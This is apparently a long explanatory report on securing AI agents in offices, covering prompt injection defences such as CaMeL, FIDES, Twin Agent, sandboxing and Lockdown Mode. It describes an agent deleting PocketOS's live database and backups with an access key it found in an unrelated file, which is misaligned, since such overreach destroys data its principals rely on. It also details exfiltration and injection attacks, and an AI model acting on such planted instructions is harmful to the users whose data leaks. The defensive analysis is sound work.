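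For attacks like the ones in the test, the true rate probably lies between those limits. Neither limit covers an attacker who studies the model and adapts, because the calculation assumes that future attacks resemble past ones. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that on 26 August 2026 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger described attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that each succeeded in three or four of five runs, and cautioned that the samples were small. Five runs are too few to establish a rate, but these successes show that attacks can work despite the result of zero in 720.

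### How carefully people approve

Asking a person to approve actions avoids some of these problems, since people and models make different mistakes. But it also creates a new one, because an agent may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 the company gave a newer figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests. Researchers have to plant dangerous requests to find out whether people notice them.

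Anthropic paid for a study of whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

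People's refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The study's breakdown also shows that a human check would have added little to the automatic one, although companies often describe a person's approval as the final safeguard behind automatic ones. Auto mode let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

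People might do better at their own jobs, since the testers were working in a test environment, on code that wasn't theirs, and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But motivation would have to make an enormous difference to close the gap. Anthropic's records of real work are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

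Many users have turned approval prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole job, but only 3% of individual requests. Plans come up less often and are easier to understand than a line of code. An office would do better to require approval only for a few important actions and to state them plainly. If Dana has to approve every search and draft, she will get used to clicking without checking. A question like "Change Northgate Timber's bank account to one ending 4471?" gives her a specific detail to confirm by phoning the supplier.

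Anthropic is also moving away from frequent approval prompts in its office products. In October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individual subscribers and teams, and said it would email the administrators of larger organisations before making the change for them. Its published results cover only Claude Code. They may carry over to the office products, but blocking the deletion of a database is a different task from noticing that a polite email to a supplier contains another supplier's prices. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for important changes to live systems.

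### Is 99% a failing grade?

Willison has long argued that a defence that works 99% of the time is no defence against an attacker, who will look for the remaining 1% and find it. "In application security, 99% is a failing grade," he wrote in September 2025, in response to an article in The Economist. The article had compared AI developers with Victorian engineers, who couldn't trust the quality of their iron and so built bridges much stronger than they needed to be. Willison mostly liked the comparison but thought it didn't apply to security, because flaws in iron occur by chance and nobody is searching for the weakest girder in order to put all the weight on it.

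Willison responds to the argument that no security measure is perfect by pointing to parameterised queries. If a programmer misapplies one, correcting the mistake restores full protection. Retraining a model after it makes a mistake changes the chance that an attack will succeed, but can't guarantee that it will fail.

Some Anthropic staff now think the odds are good enough. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said before the August results that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and that the risk from injection and data theft was far lower than with an average human reviewer. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that Anthropic should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026) quotes both in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it had still let through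 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results.

Whether a low success rate is good enough depends on how much an attacker could gain and how much the firm could lose. Suppose the furniture maker receives 20 hostile emails a year, each with a 0.1% chance of working. It then has about a 2% chance of at least one successful attack. If the worst result is a muddled delivery that costs $5,000 to fix, the expected loss is about $100 a year, which most firms would accept for a useful assistant. If an attack could redirect a $500,000 payment, the expected loss is about $10,000 a year, and a small firm might not survive losing the full $500,000.

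The calculation works for careless attackers who send the same text to everyone. Better training protects companies from them, and cutting the success rate from 5% to 0.1% would prevent 49 of every 50 successful attacks. The calculation works badly for an attacker who has chosen a target and can practise first, as Radware did with ChatGPT. The victim's risk then depends on how often the finished email succeeds, not on an average that includes earlier failures.

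Willison's grade is therefore right for anything a company can't risk losing even once, such as its customer database or control of its bank transfers. But it is too harsh on the defences themselves, which make mass attacks less profitable and force a serious attacker to spend more time and risk discovery. The two sides are also closer in practice than their slogans suggest. After the auto mode results, Willison resolved to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic writes that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", and advises developers to limit what an agent can reach before they try to improve how it behaves.

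## Can the software around the model contain a deceived agent?

Engineers who limit what an agent can reach assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, so they write ordinary code to restrict the consequences. This defence is deterministic because the code enforces its rule whatever the model outputs. One approach, which researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft have worked on, is to control how information moves inside the agent so that untrusted text never decides which tools it uses. Another is to run the whole agent in a closed environment with few ways out, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their products.

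### Separating the reader from the tools

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never sees text from outside. The quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools, and the design assumes that hostile text may take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

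Suppose Dana, the furniture maker's buyer, asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email. The controller stores the email under a name, such as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize $VAR1, so the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the result as $VAR2. The privileged model's last command is to show Dana $VAR2. A hidden instruction in the email could spoil the summary, but it never reaches the privileged model, the only one of the two that can send anything.

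The quarantined model may pass an answer directly to the privileged one only if ordinary code can check it first. For example, the code can confirm that the answer is one of five permitted categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also trusts all user input, including text a stranger has persuaded the user to paste in.

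Two years later, Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) pointed out another flaw in the design. The privileged model chooses the action, but the quarantined model often has to supply the details, such as the address a document should go to. If hostile text makes it supply the wrong address, the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the text. The paper introduced a system called CaMeL to fix this.

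### One request through CaMeL

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL using a request similar to this invented one. Dana writes, "Send Marco the price comparison he asked for on Tuesday. His address and the file name are in the meeting notes." Marco is the outside auditor for Dana's company. Aldgrove Timber joined part of the meeting and can edit the notes. Someone there has added hidden text with instructions for AI assistants to forward Dana's mailbox to Aldgrove, and with an Aldgrove address listed as Marco's.

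First, the privileged model turns Dana's request into a short program. It has seen nothing except the request and a description of the tools.

```
notes   = find_meeting_notes("Tuesday")
address = ask_reader("What is Marco's email address?", notes)
name    = ask_reader("Which file did Marco ask for?", notes)
file    = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one line at a time. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Because outsiders can edit the notes, the interpreter marks them as untrusted, and the address and file name inherit that mark.

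The quarantined model reads the notes to answer the two questions. The instruction to forward Dana's mailbox fails because no line of the program forwards anything and the quarantined model has no tools. But the model still reports the false Aldgrove address as the one Marco uses.

Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks it against a policy. Here the policy requires Dana's approval for email to anyone who isn't on the company's approved list. Marco's real address is on the list but Aldgrove's isn't, so the interpreter stops and prompts Dana for approval. With the two-model design alone, the comparison would have gone to Aldgrove.

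The hidden text can still corrupt part of the request. If it changes the file name but not Marco's address, he may receive last year's comparison. A policy that also checks who may read each file would stop him from receiving a confidential one, but it could not detect that a permitted file is the wrong one. If Dana had asked for a summary of the notes, the hidden text could have falsified that too.

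Willison described CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that was said to offer strong guarantees without adding more AI. Schneier, who is usually pessimistic about agents, thought it seemed "an important advance" (*Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, 2025). The design may also help with privacy. Reading is easier than planning, so a company could use a small quarantined model on its own machines to read private data, while a cloud provider's model does the planning and sees only the employee's request.

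The DeepMind paper itself says that prompt injection is not yet solved. Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If they are too strict, the assistant will keep interrupting people, who may then approve requests without reading them. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, admits he has trouble thinking such policies through. In a company, this work would probably fall to an administrator who doesn't know every supplier Dana deals with.

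### Labels that stay with the data

CaMeL's labelling is a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data by origin and sensitivity and uses those labels to control where the data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft studied this method formally and built an agent around it called FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

In their system, a label can list the people allowed to read an item and the people who could have written it. When the agent combines two items, *x* and *y*, the code works out the new label:

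*readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)*

*writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)*

When two items are combined, only someone allowed to read both may read the result, and anyone who could have written either one may have influenced it. Suppose Dana and Aldgrove may read Aldgrove's quotation, while Dana and a rival may read the rival's. Only Dana may then read a table comparing the two. If instructions in Aldgrove's email lead the assistant to try to send Aldgrove the table, the code blocks the attempt.

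FIDES can check two rules before a tool call. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision, and it may send data only to people allowed to read that data. The second rule limits what an attacker can steal, but it doesn't prevent injection by itself. A deceived agent could still send Dana's colleagues misleading messages made up of information they are allowed to see.

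The first rule would severely limit an ordinary agent. Once the model has read one outside email, anything it writes might reflect that email, so the code has to refuse every consequential action for the rest of the job. FIDES avoids this by giving the planning model names in place of untrusted values, as Willison proposed. It replaces only those values, so the model can still see trusted information.

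Sometimes the planning model has to know what an email says before it can choose the next step. For example, Dana might ask the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in her calendar. In FIDES, the quarantined model can say only yes or no when asked whether an email contains a request, and code enforces the format. Hostile text can make the answer wrong, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to the planning model. The quarantined model then extracts the date and names, and the controller passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model. Aldgrove could get a false meeting into Dana's calendar this way, but it couldn't make the assistant send out her files.

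Costa and colleagues guarantee that their checks stop the agent from copying secret data into a place where an attacker can read it. An attacker can still learn something by watching which actions the agent takes, as in the earlier example of an assistant that accepts or declines meetings. Preventing this would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which the researchers judged too restrictive.

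The method also depends on correct labels. FIDES assumes that an email's readers are its sender and recipients, although one of them may have shared it more widely. If Dana saves Aldgrove's quotation in an internal folder and the software labels everything in that folder as trusted, the protection fails without warning.

### Six designs and their prohibitions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six designs that follow one principle: after an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. CaMeL is an example of the fifth design in the table.

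| Design | What it forbids | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may only choose from a fixed list of actions, and never sees their results | Nothing if it is in the results, because the model doesn't read them |
| Plan, then execute | Tool results may not change which tools the agent calls, or in what order | Change the details, such as the wording of an email |
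| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document, has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no | Make the model misjudge that one document |
| Dual model | The model with tools may not read untrusted text | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model supplies |
| Code, then execute | Untrusted text may not change the program written from the user's request | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
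| Context minimisation | The model may not see the user's request when it writes the final answer | Influence the search or other action taken before the request was removed |

The last design, unlike the others, is for cases where the user is hostile or has pasted in hostile text. For example, a customer might try to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount.

A fixed plan gives limited protection if it includes a powerful tool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that can only find and move files. Hostile text could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive. They also describe an email assistant with a fixed plan to search the user's mail and reply to a message. If the message comes from an attacker, its text could make the assistant search for extra secrets and hide them in the reply in invisible characters, which the user could miss even when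 checking the draft carefully.

A company should therefore combine a fixed plan with labels. The plan stops Aldgrove from adding a step, and the labels stop its rivals' prices from being sent out in a step that Dana did ask for.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on today's language models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, and their designs prevent an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks.

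### How much work the restrictions prevent

Costa and colleagues measured the loss in completed tasks on AgentDojo, the public set of simulated office tasks, with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four settings. The table gives the share of tasks each agent finished when nobody was attacking. All three agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent has to see what its tools return before choosing its next step.

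| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks | Next step depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office mail and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

On average across the four settings, the ordinary agent finished 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES finished 50%. Hiding untrusted values therefore recovered only 8 of the 42 percentage points lost to the checks. But a company that adopted the design would see a much smaller drop in completed tasks for office mail and files than for banking or Slack.

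Part of the loss occurred because GPT-4o mixed up the names of hidden values or opened them unnecessarily. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES went from 41% to 68% on travel tasks, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks doubled to 16 percentage points. Newer models would probably do better still. The tested version of FIDES also left out the yes-or-no answers, which might have helped with some of the tasks in the last column.

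A better model won't recover the rest, because the rules are meant to block some of these tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment, and an attacker could exploit an agent that does this by putting instructions in a file.

Hiding data can also lead an agent to guess. In one task, the user asked FIDES to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see transaction amounts and dates but not descriptions. It decided a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without knowing what the payment was for. It broke no rule, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

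In the test, attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent with no checks and, by the researchers' count, never against any agent with checks. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues judged that these involved actions the policy allowed or had already blocked, or altered text without breaking a rule. The attacks came from a fixed list, which matters less here than for a classifier, because rewording an email doesn't change its label. A bigger concern is that the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real company has no list of the attacks it will face, so it will mislabel some of its data.

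*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent test of CaMeL on the same benchmark. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an undefended agent finished 61.9% of tasks and CaMeL finished 30.9%. To save computing, the test allowed CaMeL's planning model three retries instead of ten. *Twin Agent* gives the original result as about 35%, citing the June 2025 version of the DeepMind paper. On either figure, CaMeL finished roughly half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Flash is one of Google's smaller models, and the o1 results suggest that the loss would be smaller with a stronger planning model.

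### Passing a short hint across the gap

Hu and colleagues think designs like CaMeL lose so much usefulness because they plan before the agent has looked at anything. A programmer fixing a bug can't plan every step in advance, because what to try next depends on the last test result. A strict two-model agent that let nothing pass from the quarantined model to the other completed none of 232 bug-fixing tasks.

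An alternative called Twin Agent uses two nearly identical agents. The Explore Agent reads everything, including untrusted text, but can't take privileged actions. The Safe Agent can take those actions but doesn't read the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it one hint about what to do next. Code limits the hint to 100 or 200 characters, depending on the task, and a detector checks it for signs of an attack.

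The hint can be short because the Safe Agent already has most of the information it needs. Hu and colleagues assume that an attacker can't fit a persuasive instruction into a hint that short, because they had observed that attacks on the strongest recent models tend to need long texts.

Twin Agent finished 62.9% of the AgentDojo tasks, about the same as the undefended agent, and the share of successful attacks fell from 41.5% to 0.1%. Those attacks came from a fixed list, but the researchers also tried an adaptive attack on the bug-fixing tasks. They optimised short hostile hints, then planted text in bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy the hints out, which it did every time. The detector stopped most of the hints, but the Safe Agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of the 232 tasks (4.7%). The attack never worked when they reran those 11 tasks five times each, so the original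 successes seem to have been partly luck.

Twin Agent is therefore a compromise between the two kinds of defence. Ordinary code guarantees that the hint is short, but only the detector and the Safe Agent's judgement prevent a short hint from doing harm. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and the system costs about twice as much to run. The length limit is also a poor protection against false facts, because Aldgrove's bank account number would easily fit into 100 characters.

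### Putting the agent behind a wall

Companies can already buy the other kind of containment. Anthropic says it aims to limit the "blast radius", the most damage an agent could do if everything else failed. It uses a different enclosure for each of its main products.

In the ordinary chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The code can't reach the user's computer, and its files disappear after the session. This is the safest of the three arrangements but the least useful for long projects, because the agent can't open the user's files or keep its work between sessions.

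Claude Code runs on the programmer's computer. Its sandbox lets the agent read files but write only in the project folder, and blocks network access by default. Within those limits the agent can work mostly without asking permission, and Anthropic says permission prompts fell by 84%. For many users this is more convenient as well as more secure, although any job that needs the internet requires an exception.

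Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a line of code is dangerous, so Anthropic put it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user chooses a folder to share with the agent, which can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The agent's code can't access the rest of the user's computer, and the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

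Anthropic at first ran the software that runs Cowork's agent inside the virtual machine, so nothing worked if the virtual machine failed to start. It later moved that software out. Now only the code that the agent writes runs inside, and the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses that code can reach. Isolation has also made work harder for customers' security teams, because the monitoring software that companies install on their computers can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators have to collect its logs afterwards.

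For an office, the biggest limitation is that the virtual machine isolates only the computer the agent works on, while much of a company's private data is in online services. Anthropic notes that Cowork can reach only the chosen folder until the user adds connectors. If Dana connects her company mailbox and gives Cowork permission to send, the model can read Aldgrove's email and send messages without anything breaking out of the virtual machine. That gives the agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta. The company then has to limit the connector itself, for example by letting it read mail but not send it.

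### An approved destination that became the way out

Claude Cowork launched in January 2026 with a list of network addresses that its code could contact. The list included the address of Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. An outside party then reported to Anthropic that an attacker could use that address to steal files.

The attack began with a malicious file in the user's chosen folder. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to that account. Every part of the sandbox worked as Anthropic designed it, including the network filter, which allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was approved.

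EchoLeak had also used an approved Microsoft address. Anthropic concluded that putting an address on the approved list allows the agent to use every function available there. If a company approves a file-sharing site for its own documents, the agent can also upload files to other people's accounts on that site, unless the company checks which account the agent is using.

Anthropic's fix added that check. Software inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those carrying the temporary key issued to that session, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because requests from Cowork look the same as any other customer's when they reach Anthropic's servers.

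Anthropic points out that the standard isolation software had worked, but a filter it had written itself had failed. Claude Code had three similar flaws, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, in which it processed material from a project folder before asking the user whether to trust the folder. In the most direct case, an attacker's settings file could run commands as soon as a programmer opened the project.

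So a deterministic defence can fail completely if its rule is wrong or its code runs too late. But correcting the mistake restores the protection, as it does with a misapplied parameterised query.

### When the employee delivers the attack

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested the company's staff by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, presented as an ordinary request for help from a colleague. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the file that held the employee's cloud-service credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times in all, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

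The figure comes from a single prompt, so it isn't a general failure rate. It is high because the instructions came from the user, and under Anthropic's training and classifiers, whether an action counts as acceptable depends largely on what the user wants. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

The designs that separate trusted from untrusted text would have a similar problem. They treat the user's request as trusted, so CaMeL's privileged model could have written a program that read the credentials and sent them out. FIDES's first rule would also have allowed the transfer, because the software would have detected no influence from untrusted text on the decision. Its second rule would have stopped the transfer if someone had labelled the credentials as readable only by the employee.

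According to Anthropic, a network block would have stopped the message to the outside address no matter who had asked for it, and a limit on readable files would have kept the credentials away from Claude. Claude Code's sandbox has the network block by default but allows the agent to read files, so a company that wants both controls has to restrict which files the agent can read.

Anthropic's staff later posted the working prompt in Slack to discuss it, and someone noticed that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive piece of text to the thread so they would know if an agent read it.

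### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts outward communication more tightly by "deterministically" disabling features that an attacker could use to get data out. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), and began extending it to personal and small-business accounts on 4 June.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It may not show web images in its answers, and it can't download files to analyse, though users can still upload files. Deep Research and agent mode are off. These limits close the routes used by several of the published attacks. For example, EchoLeak leaked data through an image, and ShadowLeak leaked it through Deep Research's browsing tool.

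Lockdown Mode also removes most of what makes ChatGPT an agent. OpenAI says most users don't need it and recommends it for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* quoted an OpenAI help page as saying that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". The page now describes prompt injection as a known security risk.

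The setting has gaps. OpenAI says it doesn't affect network access in Codex, its coding agent. Users with personal or small-business accounts can switch it off for a single chat. In larger organisations, it doesn't automatically disable connected apps, because some essential work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises against allowing any action that changes data unless administrators are sure an attacker won't see the result. For example, if an administrator lets the assistant post comments on a public project page, a deceived assistant could leak private data in those comments.

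Even so, Lockdown Mode is a sensible choice for a lawyer or finance director who mainly wants to ask questions about confidential files. It reduces the agent to something close to a 2023 search assistant, with the leaks later found in those assistants mostly closed.

### Which office jobs fit

Critics of isolation say it blocks the work people want agents to do. The AgentDojo results support this criticism for some kinds of work but not others, depending mainly on who decides the next step.

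Jobs fit well when the employee's request determines the steps. Dana can ask the agent to send her manager a summary of this week's supplier emails, or to tell her regular contacts about her holiday. She can also ask it to send every invoice from this month to the accounts department. For that job, a model with no tools can examine each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could get a hostile file sent to accounts, but could have done the same with a real invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think most requests to an email and calendar assistant are of this kind, and only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks required the agent to choose its steps from what it had read. But researchers wrote those tasks, and the mix in a real office may be different.

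Containment is a poor fit for jobs in which what the agent reads has to determine what it does next. Someone who asks an agent to work through a to-do list wants it to follow the instructions in each item. An agent that investigates a fault has to change its plan after every result, and one that runs a shared inbox has to take requests from strangers. A company can give such an agent a menu of permitted actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding a message, and let a quarantined model choose among them. That works for routine requests, but the agent will have to hand unusual ones to a person.

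Replies to outsiders are harder to classify. Dana might say, "Answer Aldgrove's email with the information they're asking for." The steps are fixed, but Aldgrove decides what the assistant looks for. Strict labels would prevent the assistant from sending a rival's prices or next year's oak forecast. The forecast would be blocked because Aldgrove isn't yet among its permitted readers. Dana's manager may be happy to share it, but the software can't treat Aldgrove's claim of permission as proof.

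The company can still use the assistant for this job. The assistant can find the forecast and draft the reply, and the manager only has to decide whether to add Aldgrove to the forecast's list of permitted readers.

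## Would agents be safe if nobody attacked them?

A list of permitted readers protects the oak forecast only if the list is correct. If Dana's manager adds Aldgrove to a whole folder by mistake, the assistant can send out all of it without breaking a rule, even if nobody deceives it. So a perfect cure for prompt injection would leave some of the danger. Employees would still come across files that someone had left open to them, and agents would still use their own permissions on behalf of people who lack them. An agent trying to finish a job could still destroy data or get into places it shouldn't. Companies can prevent much of this with controls they already have, but some of it depends on how the model behaves.

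### Files that were open all along

Microsoft 365 Copilot follows each employee's existing permissions, so it protects a file only if someone has set that file's permissions correctly. Oversharing means employees can open more than their jobs require. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025) attributes most oversharing to settings rather than bad intentions. For example, someone leaves a shared site open to the whole company, or a folder's permissions don't match those of the site that contains it.

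Suppose the furniture maker's personnel manager saved a salary spreadsheet four years ago on a site that every employee can open. To find it by hand, Dana would have to know about the site and click through its folders. But the assistant's retrieval step compares the meaning of her question with every passage she can open. If she asks what senior buyers usually earn, the spreadsheet may come up even though she didn't know it existed. *From Oversharing to Optimization* (alexpozin, 2024), a post on Microsoft's blog, gives a similar example in which an employee asks about the company's structure and the answer includes a confidential reorganisation. A merger plan could be revealed in the same way.

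During the Australian government's 2024 trial of Copilot, one agency's representative called this "a governance and data management issue - not a Copilot issue". The representative was right about the cause, since the permission was wrong before Copilot arrived. But the harm also depends on how many people find the file. As an invented example, if 400 employees can open the salary list and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of finding it by accident, the company can expect one discovery every two and a half years. If one in 20 of those employees asks the assistant a question that the list answers, 20 people will see it in the first year. A company could therefore tolerate careless permissions for years and be unable to once it adopts an assistant.

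There is good evidence that this happens, but nobody has measured well how often. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls oversharing the "single largest data security risk" for organisations deploying Copilot. Microsoft sells tools to fix the problem, but the claim is more credible because it is also a warning about Microsoft's own product.

The best independent evidence comes from the Australian trial of Copilot. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* reports that some staff reached documents they should not have had permission to open, largely because their organisations had not secured the files before adopting Copilot. The agency gives no count. It also found that Copilot did not recognise the confidentiality labels some departments had applied with another company's software. Staff interviewed feared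 this could expose restricted files, but Microsoft said Copilot had a built-in safeguard.

Surveys provide less evidence. Gartner (2024) reported that almost 60% of respondents to its 2023 survey on Microsoft 365 named oversharing, data loss and content sprawl among the biggest risks, but the survey measured concern, not incidents. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot has access to three million sensitive data records per organization* (2025) reports the number of confidential records that Copilot accessed, as counted by the security company Concentric AI. An accountant's assistant has to open confidential accounts, so this count doesn't show how much of the access was improper.

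With a search chatbot, the salaries usually stay inside the company, but an agent can publish them. If Dana's manager asks it to write and publish a job advertisement with "typical pay for the role", it could take the figures from the spreadsheet. The Digital Transformation Agency considered a similar case, in which an employee unknowingly puts sensitive data into a public document. It found it unclear whether the blame lay with the person who stored the data, the person who wrote the document or the person who approved it.

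### Three agents and a confidential memo

When agents hand work to one another, a company also has to keep track of whose permissions each agent is using. Tallam (2026) argues in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that this problem would remain even if prompt injection were solved. Similarly, websites still needed rules about who could see what after parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

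In Tallam's example, a company is deciding what another business is worth, and an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change the valuation. An orchestrator agent divides up the request, a retrieval agent fetches the documents, and a synthesis agent writes the summary. The retrieval agent can open the deal room, where most of the documents are, but not the review committee's workspace, which holds a memo about a possible liability.

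In this version the memo stays secret, but if the summary doesn't mention that a source is missing, the analyst may assume the summary is complete and overvalue the business.

Now change one detail. Suppose the review committee uses the same retrieval agent, so an administrator has given it access to the committee's workspace.

1. The analyst, who can't open the memo, asks for the summary.
2. The orchestrator asks the retrieval agent for everything about liabilities.
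3. The retrieval agent opens the memo. The workspace checks the agent's permission, which is valid.
4. The synthesis agent receives the text and puts the liability in the summary. It never tries to open the workspace, so no check applies to it.

The administrator granted the permission in order to help the committee, but it let the analyst, whom the committee had shut out, learn what the memo says. This is another confused deputy problem, this time without anyone tricking the deputy.

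Giving every agent all of the analyst's permissions would keep the memo safe, but an agent that needed only the accounts could then read the analyst's mail as well. Tallam requires that authority never grow as it passes from agent to agent, and that the analyst's own permission be necessary but not sufficient. In terms of sets, the retrieval agent may open only files that meet all three conditions:

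*allowed = analyst may open ∩ orchestrator passed on for this task ∩ agent may open*

The agent can open the memo for the committee but not for the analyst, because the memo isn't in the analyst's set.

Permissions can also change while agents are working. If the analyst leaves the deal team at noon, a check made only when the job began will let the agents carry on. Checking at every file is safer but may stop the job halfway, and checking just before delivery may waste all the work. Passes that expire after a set time are a poor fit for fast agents. An agent that makes ten calls a second on a five-minute pass could make up to 3,000 calls after an administrator withdraws the permission. With a pass limited to 25 calls, it could make at most 25, however fast it runs. Tallam cites a formal analysis by Vladyslav Parakhin that favours limits on the number of calls.

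The formula fails when the secret lies in a combination of files. Suppose every employee of the furniture maker can see the directors' calendar and travel bookings. The calendar shows meetings with a merger lawyer, and the bookings show the finance director visiting Aldgrove's sawmill the same week. An agent that combines the two could reveal a takeover plan to any employee who asks why the director is away. The formula allows this because the employee may open both files. The labels in Microsoft's FIDES would allow it too, since anyone who may read two items may also read their combination. People who handle classified documents call this the mosaic effect, and Tallam says nobody has solved it in general. A company can forbid the combinations it foresees and record which sources went into each answer.

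Tallam, who works for the vendor Kamiwaza AI, also reports three faults in a live business AI platform, none involving an attacker. In one, when the platform couldn't limit users to a particular workspace as it should have, it gave them general access, and their later requests reached material outside the workspace. In another, it told users they had entered a workspace although the limit had never taken effect. In the third, it did not fully check whether add-on agents ran genuine software, which matters only if someone supplies a different version.

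Tallam acknowledges that three faults in one system can't show how common such failures are. Programmers were making mistakes like these long before anyone used agents. Engineers fixed the two workspace faults in an ordinary way, by making the system refuse the request whenever the limit fails.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Even a single agent can have broader permissions than its job needs, and it may use them to do damage. PocketOS is a startup that makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment on 24 April 2026 when it deleted the company's live database. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* adds that the agent had hit a problem with its credentials,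 found an access key in an unrelated file and used it.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same command wiped the backups held with the cloud provider, Railway, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Some customers could hardly do business during the outage. PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

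The story comes from Jer Crane, the founder, who had reason to blame his suppliers. Even by his account, the agent's bad decision was only part of the cause. Someone had left a key where the agent could read it, the key worked on live data, and one command could destroy both the database and its backups. A careless new employee could have done the same damage, though probably more slowly than the agent, which took nine seconds.

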